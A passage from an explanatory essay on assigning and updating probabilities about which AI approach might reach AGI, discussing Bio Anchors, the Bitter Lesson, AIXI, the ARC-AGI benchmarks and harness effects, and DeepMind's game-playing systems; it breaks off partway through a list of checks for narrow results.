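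The model is about when AGI will arrive, but its formula is also useful for comparing approaches. With v = 1, the chance of success within t years is t ÷ (N + n + t − 1). This is the simple Lindy rule with N − 1 years added to the age. The Lindy rule therefore has much the same flaw as Laplace's, because it gives a one-year-old approach a 50% chance of being displaced within a year. A forecaster who thinks a newly dominant approach has only a 10% chance of losing its place in its first year would set N = 10. The chance of transformers being displaced within three years then falls from 25% to 3/21, or 14%.

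The formula also implies that past failure should count only a little against an old approach. Suppose one approach has had ten years of serious effort and another forty, and each had a 1 in 50 chance of producing AGI in its first year. Their chances for next year are 1 in 60 and 1 in 90, so thirty extra years of failure have made the older approach only a third less likely to succeed. The difference may be even smaller if the forecaster counts computing power instead of years, since most of the computing power ever used for AI is recent.

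### What the brain can and cannot prove

The human brain is a neural network that learns, and it is generally intelligent. Alexander sees this as a reason to think AGI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning. The brain is good evidence that some neural network with some learning rule is enough for general intelligence. But almost every candidate approach uses a neural network that learns, so the brain gives little reason to favor one over another.

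Which approach works most like the brain depends on how a forecaster matches AI development to biology. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, describes two ways to do this. In the first, training corresponds to evolution and the trained network to the brain, which fits Amodei's guess that pretraining does some of what evolution did for people. In the second, the programmers' code corresponds to the genome and training to a lifetime of learning. The essay favours the second because people wrote all the familiar learning algorithms themselves rather than finding them by automated search. It also points out that people keep learning while they work through a problem, building on what they learned a moment earlier. On this view, the brain is a point in favour of continual learning. The essay still cites GPT-3 as proof of how far a simple,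 human-designed learning algorithm can go.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI. Nobody knew the true figure, so she took a weighted average of several biological "anchors", including one based on the computing power of a human brain and another based on all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution. She then projected when developers could afford that much computation. Alexander reports her results in *Biological Anchors* as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

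An average like this needs a share for "none of these", for the same reason that a list of approaches needs a catch-all. If a forecaster reserves 15% for the possibility that no affordable amount of computation would be enough, her probability of AGI by this method can't exceed 85%, however cheap computing becomes. The weights on the other anchors turned out to matter less. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the forecast hardly changes if only the most plausible one remains.

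Cotra's biggest error was assuming that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was nearer 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected effective computing power to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over six years, that compounds to a difference of almost 700 times.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of imaginary dialogues. He noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy very differently from brains, and he saw no reason to think they use computation in the same way. He also objected that a change of approach would make the estimate irrelevant. Cotra had assumed that the computation needed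 for a fixed task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that if this described all progress, the techniques of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo. He thought this absurd, because the techniques that mattered did not yet exist in 2006.

Yudkowsky imagined Open Philanthropy replying that the estimate still works as a soft upper bound, because if deep learning would produce AGI by 2050 through brute force, a better approach could only bring the date forward. He answered that brute force might not work at all, and that a scaled-up GPT would probably level off not far beyond GPT-3. That guess now looks wrong. Alexander finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has occurred. But Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, whether deep learning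 succeeded early or someone found a better method first. Alexander thinks this argument was basically right, although AGI has not yet arrived.

Cotra's estimate of when AGI will arrive is most useful here for showing how long rival approaches have to displace the current one. Suppose that transformers are sufficient and would reach AGI in 2052, Cotra's original date. By the simple Lindy rule, there is a 74% chance that something displaces them before then. Alexander reports that putting recent growth figures into a later model of Davidson's moves the date to 2030, which lowers the chance of displacement to 31%. Anyone who accepts that model and believes transformers are sufficient should therefore give the current approach a much higher prior than the 2052 date would suggest.

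### The Bitter Lesson and its missing date

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" offers a prior based on the history of AI research. He thinks the same pattern has repeated for 70 years. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a rival method that relies on search and learning, and that improves with more computing power. He attributes this pattern to computing getting steadily cheaper while researchers plan as if they will always have about as much of it as they have today.

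His first example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves. Michael Nielsen, a science writer who calls himself a non-expert outsider, points out that Deep Blue also relied on chess knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess expertise. One set the value of a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's developers considered it critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen therefore counts Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and chess knowledge. He guesses, without claiming any evidence, that a program built like AlphaZero would have lost badly to it on 1997 computers.

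He accepts that AlphaZero later supported Sutton's view, but he objects that Sutton says general methods win "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. Two decades passed between Deep Blue and AlphaZero in chess, but the comparable step in Go took a year. AlphaGo learned from 30 million human moves before it beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in 2017 without any human games. A hybrid could therefore produce the first AGI even if Sutton is right about the long run.

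Genewein and colleagues also doubt that computing power alone explains AI's progress. They argue that brute-force search fails in almost every serious domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from more efficient search. Nielsen adds that nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system, and that human insight has done more than faster chips to speed up the factoring of large numbers. Symbolic methods are strongest where people can write down exact rules, which they can't do for most cognitive work.

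The Bitter Lesson is a reason to give hand-built hybrids a lower prior, but only a moderately lower one if AGI may come soon. It does not help choose between language models and experience-first learning, since both improve with computing power, and Amodei and Sutton each say the lesson supports their own side.

### Arguments from theory

Genewein and colleagues also make a theoretical case that the current paradigm could achieve a great deal. It rests on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the report. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each one a prior probability that shrinks exponentially with the length of the shortest program that produces it, so simpler environments are more probable. After every observation, AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with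 the highest expected total reward across all the environments that remain possible. No other agent can get a higher total reward when averaged over all computable environments with the prior weights.

No computer can run AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues link it to language models through pretraining. Pretraining minimises log-loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. In principle, a large enough model that minimised log-loss over broad enough data would approach AIXI's ideal predictor. They also cite work suggesting that this predictor could provide most of AIXI's capability. Developers would then need to add planning and search to make it a general agent, and current language-model agents already have some of both.

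The argument rests on the assumptions that the model is expressive enough and that the training method can find the right weights. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is neither complete nor conclusive. It also includes no date or budget. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need explosively growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence, and a result about unlimited resources doesn't show what a real data centre can do.

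AIXI also resembles the rival approaches at least as much as it resembles a language model. It learns from the results of its own actions, never stops updating, and plans with a model of its environment, so Sutton and LeCun could both cite it in support of their approaches. The theory supports the claim that several approaches may be enough to produce general intelligence, but it gives almost no reason to expect any particular one to do so first.

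Sublime (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion in *The AI Race*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. He argues that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI because of how they work. He expects an AGI to be general, adaptable and creative, to have common sense, and to remember past problems so that it doesn't repeat its mistakes. One of his examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It beat top players but could at first play only one of the game's three races (sets of units), and only on maps it knew, whereas even a human beginner can switch races and still play, though less well.

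AlphaStar's failure to adapt doesn't show that no deep network could adapt. Its developers trained it on a narrow task, so the failure may be due more to its training than to the limits of neural networks. Sublime also defines AGI as a superintelligent agent that does any intellectual task faster and better than a person, which is a much higher bar than human level at most cognitive work. A forecaster could agree with him about the higher bar and still expect deep learning to reach the lower one.

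Sublime's demand for lasting memory is close to what Genewein and colleagues call continual learning, which they list among the clear weaknesses of today's models. Critics and supporters disagree about whether developers can add it to a deep network, but since both point to the same gap, a forecaster has some reason to move probability from the plain language-model route to the extended one before looking at any test scores.

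## How far one result should move the probabilities

Once a forecaster has starting probabilities, she can use Bayes' rule to update them on results. A result should move the probabilities only to the extent that it was more likely under some of the rival hypotheses than under others.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the language-model route is sufficient for AGI. The next large model then gets the top mark in a national medical exam, and newspapers cover it for a week. People who think the route is sufficient might have given that result a 97% chance. But people who expect a plateau might have given it 94%, because medical exams are so similar to the text the model trained on. The likelihood ratio is 0.97 ÷ 0.94, or 1.03, so her estimate rises from 60% to about 61%.

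A small company has a language model do its bookkeeping for three months without retraining it. The model makes plenty of mistakes, but by the end it rarely repeats one that the staff have corrected. This result wouldn't make the news, but someone who agrees with Sutton that frozen weights prevent a system from adapting might have given it only a 15% chance, while someone who agrees with Amodei might have given it 60%. The ratio is 4, so a forecaster who started out 60% confident in Amodei's view would move to 86%. If the model had kept repeating its mistakes, the ratio would have been 0.40 ÷ 0.85, and she would have dropped to 41%.

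### Results that everyone already knows

Most of the evidence about AI approaches was public before the forecaster began. Scientists do count old results as evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein's general relativity explained it, and the anomaly was still good evidence for the theory. But if the forecaster already knows that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, she is certain of it whichever hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the win can't support any hypothesis. That conclusion seems wrong, and philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

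The usual solution is to ask how probable each hypothesis would have made the result for someone who didn't know it yet, as Davidson does by imagining a person isolated since 1956. This works for Mercury because the equations give the same anomaly whoever does the calculation. "Language models are sufficient for AGI" has no equations, so the forecaster has to guess what she would have expected in 2016, and she can't forget what happened next. People also fit their hypotheses to what they already know. Anyone writing a theory of AI progress today will make sure it allows for ChatGPT, so that fit is only weak evidence for the theory.

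A vague hypothesis has a similar advantage even when the results are new, because its supporters can stretch it to fit them, as they can with the catch-all. Someone who believes only that "progress will be uneven" should assign a probability of one third each to a low, a middling and a high score on a new test. If the score is high and he says he expected exactly that, he is treating the one-third probability as if it were 1, which makes his evidence look three times as strong as it is.

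Writing down predictions before the result is known solves both problems. The result's probability isn't already 100%, and nobody can stretch a hypothesis to fit it afterwards.

### Asking Yudkowsky for his predictions

Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, argued about this with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Ngo questioned Yudkowsky's use of expected utility theory, which describes an agent that weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky expected any very capable AI to work roughly like this. Ngo asked which successful predictions the theory had made. Yudkowsky replied that it predicts that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. Ngo objected that "any theory can do that".

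Yudkowsky thought the demand was unreasonable. He argued that people had already noticed most of what the theory implies, just as they knew that people enjoy sex long before evolutionary psychology explained why. That fact still counts as evidence, because without evolution organisms might just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills. He added that there are only two major data points on general intelligence, natural selection and human beings, and that both are old. In his view, someone who refuses to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it.

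Ngo replied that people have often greatly overestimated how much existing data favoured an elegant theory that fit it, and that testable predictions are almost the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky is right about the logic, since a likelihood ratio depends on what a theory implies and not on when somebody worked out the implication. But Ngo's point matters more in a dispute between camps, because an outsider can't check whether someone who derives an implication after the event would have derived it beforehand.

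In another of their conversations, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions, around 2008 to 2015, of what AI would be able to do before AGI. "Not especially that come to mind," he answered. He didn't claim that his model of the future could predict such things, except in "a rare flash of predictability". This is consistent, but a theory that doesn't predict the stages before AGI spreads its probability thinly over them, so it should lose probability to any rival that gave more probability to what happened. Yudkowsky accepted this in the case of GPT-3, which he called some evidence for Amodei's view because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction". Graphs that show smooth progress in hindsight didn't impress him unless somebody had used them to make predictions at the time.

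Yudkowsky did make a prediction that others could score. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected more gradual progress, recorded it in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They forecast whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. A success would favour Yudkowsky by a ratio of 2, which Christiano called one bit of credit (a bit is one doubling of the odds). A failure would favour Christiano by 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about an eighth of a bit.

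Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. His current estimate has to equal the average of his possible later estimates, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, the absence of a gold had to lower his estimate to about 23.7%. A forecaster who would raise her estimate after a success but not lower it after a failure is being inconsistent.

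In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the result did not come from a narrow, task-specific method. The prediction market on the bet resolved Yes, and Christiano agreed.

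It is less clear what the bet showed. One commenter thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's would be far too much and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano largely accepted this, because the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man rather than their whole views of AI. The bet also had little to do with rival approaches, since both men were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. Commenters in 2022 were discussing special-purpose solvers for geometry and inequalities. If Yudkowsky and Christiano had given separate probabilities that such a solver and a general language model would win the medal, the same medal would have been much better evidence about which approach works.

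### What Chollet expected language models to fail at

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher, published ARC-AGI-1, a test that language models could clearly fail. It is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones doesn't help. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he wanted a test that knowledge alone couldn't pass.

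The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) why language models should fail. A base model, which answers without reasoning at length first, can only memorise patterns in its training data and fill in the gaps between them, so it can't solve a puzzle unlike any it has seen, however easy. Chollet concluded that language models are a dead end for AGI. According to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet said on Patel's podcast that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years, because its success drew money away from other ideas.

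For five years the scores fitted Chollet's view. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, puts performance on ARC-AGI-1 below 20% until 2024, even though language models grew enormously in that time. Then OpenAI made a breakthrough with o1 and o3, language models that reason at length before answering, which works a little like a search through possible solutions. Base models were still doing poorly on the same puzzles in March 2026, so Chollet's explanation of why they fail has held up well. But his claim that the whole route is a dead end now needs a different argument.

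ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that need several steps and take people about 300 seconds. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%, and the big commercial models also made progress. The foundation suspects that the commercial models had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the code ARC uses, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but weaker evidence that seeing the data explains its score, because a model that has learned the format may still have to work out each rule.

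ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report the foundation issued before the release, listed the new abilities the games would demand, including exploration, planning and memory. The score for each level is the number of moves a typical successful person needed, divided by the number the AI needed, and then squared. An AI that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1%, so an AI can complete some levels and still have a tiny score. A human score of 100% means only that at least two of ten testers finished each game. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

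| System | Date | Test conditions | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Official minimal set-up | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Official minimal set-up | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The top score of 0.50% should barely change the probabilities. The foundation designs each test to be easy for people and hard for AI, so the first models to try this one were almost certain to do badly, whether or not their approach can lead to AGI. How fast scores rose afterwards is more informative.

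### Two readings of the same scores

A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, keeps a record and passes its moves to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the choice of harness matters. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest messages with summaries (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Provider Adapter harness makes the same two changes for Astra.

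On one reading, these scores show that the language-model approach worked. Neither change is a new core learning method, and both are standard in OpenAI's products. Astra also reached 62.7% in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that those notes described the games as compact logical rules, which Astra used to plan its moves. This counts against LeCun's claim that language models can't predict the consequences of actions. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation says that before the launch it thought AI might need many more moves than people, even in the games it could solve.

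On the other reading, the route worked only after developers added things that Chollet's critique did not cover. Base models still fail the 2019 puzzles. Long reasoning produced the breakthrough on those, and managing the model's memory from outside produced the near-perfect score on the games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score in the standard harness. The foundation had also listed memory among the abilities the games would test, and the adapter supplies some of it from outside. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints from independent researchers that the record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation.

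A harness can certainly contribute too much to a score. Researchers built one around a few of the public games, and it took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. But the adapter contains no strategies for particular games, and it raised Astra's score on games that the public has never seen. Strands Agents, which makes a general-purpose harness, has self-reported a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5. If that figure holds up, it could mean that the harness deserves the credit, or that an earlier model already had the ability and lacked only a decent memory.

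In its spring paper, the foundation predicted that the most general harness ideas would end up inside the models, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which began as a way to get GPT-3 to reason in steps and later became part of o1. If this continues, the distinction between a model and its harness will matter less each year.

Suppose a forecaster initially gives the language-model route a 50% chance of being sufficient. The likelihoods below are only illustrative, but they show how much the choice of reading matters.

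On the first reading, the result is that a language model learned unfamiliar games as efficiently as people within about six months of the games' release. She puts the chance of this result at 60% if the route is sufficient and 20% if it isn't. Because the result is three times as likely if the route is sufficient, her probability that it is sufficient rises from 50% to 75%.

The second description is that a language model with long reasoning and a managed memory mastered a set of closed games with fixed rules. This description is less demanding, so it gets a higher probability on both sides, say 80% and 60%. A sceptic can easily accept it, because everything worth learning about a short game fits into a set of notes, which may not be true of a job that lasts for years. The ratio is 1.33, so her probability rises only to 57%.

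Both descriptions are true, so instead of picking the one she prefers, she should estimate the probability of the whole result, including the help from the adapter, the simplicity of the games and how fast the scores rose. The 62.7% seems to favor the first description, since Astra reached it without the adapter. But she is choosing these likelihoods after seeing the scores, which is a reason to keep the ratio well below 3, even before she allows for how little puzzle games resemble most paid work.

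The second reading matters more for a narrower claim, that pretraining alone will lead to AGI, and here the evidence favours Chollet. If the claim were true, base models should probably have mastered ARC-AGI-1 by now. A forecaster might assign a 10% probability to their continued failure if the claim is true and 70% if it is false, which would lower her probability for the claim from 50% to about 13%.

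### Forecast, look, score

ARC Prize is already considering what its next tests should measure, and mentions open-ended innovation as a possibility. A forecaster who wants to learn from the next one should do the following:

1. Before any scores come out, divide the possible results into bands and write down the probability of each band under each hypothesis. Each set of probabilities has to add up to 100%. She should also fix the date, the harness and the spending limit.
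2. Look at the result on that date, under those conditions.
3. Apply Bayes' rule, using the probabilities she wrote down for the band that the result fell into.

Here is how that might look for the best score one year after release, again with invented likelihoods and a starting probability of 50%:

| Best score after a year | If the language-model route is sufficient | If it is not | Likelihood ratio | New probability that it is sufficient |
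|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 10% | 35% | 0.29 | 22% |
| 25% to 75% | 30% | 35% | 0.86 | 46% |
| Above 75% | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |

The forecast has to specify the harness because Astra's two results, if repeated, would fall into different bands. A result of 62.7% would lower her probability slightly, to 46%, and one of 99.9% would raise it to 67%.

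## What a narrow system's success shows

GPT-6 Astra and the other models that played ARC's games are general systems, but much of the evidence for rival approaches comes from narrow ones. A forecaster interpreting a narrow success should distinguish the trained network from the training recipe that produced it, because a forecast about a learning approach is about the recipe. A network that can only play Go will never do bookkeeping, but the same recipe might produce networks that do other things.

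### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations of a game and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. DeepMind added neural networks that suggest moves and judge positions. According to commenters in *AlphaGo*, an online discussion from early 2016, the program learned from human moves in 160,000 games, then improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion 5–0.

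DeepMind then built three successors, and each needed less help from people than the last:

| Program | What it no longer needed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Hand-written formulas for judging positions | Human games, the rules, a score |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games | The rules, a score, the symmetry of the Go board |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The symmetry, and most tuning for each game | The rules, a score, a list of possible moves |
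| MuZero (2019) | The rules, when planning | A score, a list of possible moves, a working copy of the game to practise on |

The rules of Go stay the same if someone rotates or reflects the board, so DeepMind could turn each position into eight training examples. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues stopped using this symmetry and used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves.

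In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and beat the shogi champion Elmo with 90 wins and eight losses. It examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, because its network was much better at picking moves worth considering. But each game needed its own network, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, a trained shogi network can't play Go well.

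AlphaZero also had a lot of help that is easy to overlook. It had the exact rules, so it could work out the result of any sequence of moves and tell when a game was over and who had won. In chess, its network gave a probability to each of 4,672 moves, and the program set the illegal ones to zero. It could also practise almost without limit, playing 21 million games of Go in 34 hours on thousands of specialised chips. A commenter in *AlphaGo* guessed that a human professional might be familiar with 100,000 games, and others thought that was too high.

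MuZero removed the largest remaining piece of help, a ready-made model of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program learns its own model instead. MuZero turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. For each action it considers, it computes a new hidden state and predicts the immediate reward, the best next moves and the eventual outcome. MuZero is trained only to predict those three things accurately, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble a chessboard.

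MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same method also set a record on 57 Atari video games, where its median score was about 20 times the human testers' level. That took 20 billion frames of play, or more than ten years at normal speed. A more economical version used 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, and still scored about seven times the human level. (A later descendant, EfficientZero, needed far less.)

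Schrittwieser and colleagues did not address games with hidden information, such as poker, and MuZero's model allowed only one possible result for each action. Longer searches helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because its learned model was less accurate in Atari.

This series of programs is the best evidence for experience-first learning, since each step replaced human knowledge with the program's own practice and the results held up or improved. But even someone who doubts that approach could have expected it to work on board games, where a program can easily play huge numbers of practice games and the score is always clear. AlphaZero is therefore only weak evidence that experience-first learning can reach AGI, with a likelihood ratio a little above 1. MuZero is slightly stronger evidence because it learned without being given the rules, and most real tasks don't come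 with a rulebook.

### The 2017 dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thought a single AI system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario he and the economist Robin Hanson called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on a huge stock of specialised knowledge and components, built up by many companies. They had already argued about this for years when AlphaGo Zero became a concrete case in their debate.

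Yudkowsky set out his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that players had accumulated over centuries, and played better as a result. It was also simpler than AlphaGo, with one network instead of two, and it reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky argued that, on Hanson's view, a single laboratory shouldn't have been able to get so far ahead without specialised parts from a market of suppliers.

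Yudkowsky also stressed how fast Go programs had improved. Within about two years, they went from having no real chance against a professional to being far better than any human. No program had improved its own design, so apparently even ordinary research could produce a sudden jump. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress this fast.

Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system in which a program can play itself forever. He pointed out that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He allowed that the real world might contain many facts that no amount of fast thinking can replace, but suggested that if Hanson's side wanted to rely on that assumption, they should write it down and watch for evidence against it. He agreed that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI.

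Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman results. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression finds patterns that nobody could spot by eye. These tools work in many fields, but all of them together had not come close to AGI. AlphaGo Zero added one more. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. The discovery of another good tool is weak evidence about whether a few of them would be enough for AGI.

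He thought the best evidence would come from the systems with the broadest abilities, and the human brain was arguably the only one available. If such systems turn out to be complicated inside, general intelligence probably needs complexity. By this standard, today's language models are better evidence than any Go program because their abilities are broader.

Several commenters thought Hanson was treating weak evidence as no evidence. Earlier Go programs had combined many pieces of hand-built knowledge, and AlphaGo Zero replaced them with a single learning method, which is at least a small example of complexity turning out to be unnecessary. Suppose a result like AlphaGo Zero had a probability of 0.5 if a few simple tools are enough for AGI and 0.3 if AGI needs many. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or 1.67. Someone who gave "a few tools are enough" a 50% chance should move to about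 63%, and someone who gave it 20% to about 29%. Hanson's position would make sense only if the two probabilities were almost equal.

Hanson had a better answer, comparing AlphaGo Zero to a big terrorist attack. The attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each quiet day is slight evidence that they aren't, and the whole record may show no trend. Using the numbers above, if the chance of such a breakthrough in any two-year period is 0.5 on the few-tools view and 0.3 otherwise, the chances of a quiet period are 0.5 and 0.7, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.71. One breakthrough and one quiet period give a combined ratio of 1.19. A second quiet period lowers it to 0.85, so the whole record then counts slightly against the few-tools view.

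Some commenters replied that AlphaGo Zero might have been the third or fourth success for the same small set of tools, since neural networks had recently transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games. One commenter, who found Hanson more convincing, said he would change his mind if AI systems kept gaining ability over many years without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the right sort of evidence. MuZero, two years later, was a small step in that direction because it learned something that AlphaZero's designers had programmed in, but it was still limited to games.

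When AlphaGo appeared in 2016, Yudkowsky took it as a sign that researchers had found something fundamental about intelligence. A commenter in *AlphaGo* answered that this argument "proves too much", because people could have said the same when programs mastered draughts and chess. Searching through huge numbers of possibilities then seemed to be the key to intelligence, with only better engineering left to do. That turned out to be wrong, and chess programs led to better chess programs rather than to general intelligence.

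The objection is a good reason for caution, but the two cases differ. Deep Blue's thousands of chess features were useless for Go, which computers took almost twenty more years to master. AlphaGo Zero's method worked for chess and shogi within months, with few changes. A forecaster who asked whether the method worked on another game would have got a different answer in 1997 than in 2017.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about AlphaGo Zero, its success would not help much in choosing between Amodei, Sutton and LeCun, who all believe in a few general methods that learn from a lot of data. It is mainly evidence against systems that depend on hand-built knowledge.

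### AlphaStar and the trouble with speed

DeepMind's next big target, StarCraft II, lacks several of the features that made Go easier for AI. Players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and they can't see what the opponent is doing unless they send units to look. The game also has far too many possible actions for AlphaZero's kind of search.

DeepMind went back to human data for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. Korzekwa (2019) explains in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that AlphaStar first learned from a large database of human matches. Hundreds of versions then played one another in a league, some for the equivalent of 200 years. The program received a list of units with their positions and health, so it didn't have to read a screen.

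In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional player TLO 5–0, although he was not playing his usual race. A week later it beat MaNa, a stronger player, by the same score. In January 2019 MaNa won a live rematch against a new version that could see only about one screen of the map at a time. He found an attack that it couldn't handle. DeepMind later released slower versions on the public European servers, and in late 2019 it announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players.

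Critics who watched the games called AlphaStar a real advance in reinforcement learning but not much of a step towards AGI. They were impressed that it had learned anything useful among so many possible actions, and they thought its control of units in battle was superb. But it followed a few standard plans and rarely adjusted them to the opponent's actions. In one game it trapped its own units behind its factories. It could have lifted a factory off the ground to let them out, but it destroyed one instead and started rebuilding it before the units had left. The critics concluded that it had learned which actions tend to win without learning why.

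Paul Christiano was not convinced that this showed a fundamental limit. He saw causal reasoning as another kind of computation that a large enough network could learn through training, and AlphaStar's network was tiny by today's standards. The version that made the factory blunder was also only partway through training. AlphaStar's mistakes are good evidence that it didn't understand the game as a person does, but only weak evidence about what the same training method could achieve with a bigger network.

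It was hard to say whether AlphaStar had even outplayed the professionals. In the second match, MaNa averaged 270 actions per minute and AlphaStar only 180. MaNa's fastest five seconds were also faster, at a rate of 615 against 495, so DeepMind could say that its program played at human speed. But Korzekwa looked at the actions themselves and found that MaNa peaked early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between two selections to almost no effect, while AlphaStar peaked in the middle of battles, when every command mattered.

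He then studied 15 matches between human professionals. Their peaks during combat were mostly between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he couldn't say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 450 with useful commands. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for at least five seconds on six occasions, with no wasted clicks. He concluded that it probably won through speed. The comparison was harder than he had expected for a game that records every command, because separating necessary actions from nervous clicking took a lot of judgement. He expected the same problem to be worse for driving or writing novels, which have no agreed score.

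Korzekwa concluded that either AI could now plan ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics, or a player could win a game that seemed to require these skills without being very good at them. If the second explanation is plausible, the win is much weaker evidence of planning than it first appears. The same reasoning applies to many narrow results.

### Four checks for a narrow result

These cases suggest four questions to ask before giving a narrow success much weight:

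1. What did people supply? The list should include human examples, rules, a simulator, a score, a menu of possible actions and any special access to information. AlphaStar's list of units belongs here as much as AlphaGo's human games do.
2. Does the recipe work on other tasks without changes? AlphaZero's did, on three board games. When DeepMind moved to StarCraft, it had to change the recipe and bring back human examples.
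3. Can one trained network do several of the tasks? For AlphaZero the answer is no. A recipe that needs a fresh training run for every task would be an expensive way to replace an office worker, whose job includes hundreds of them.
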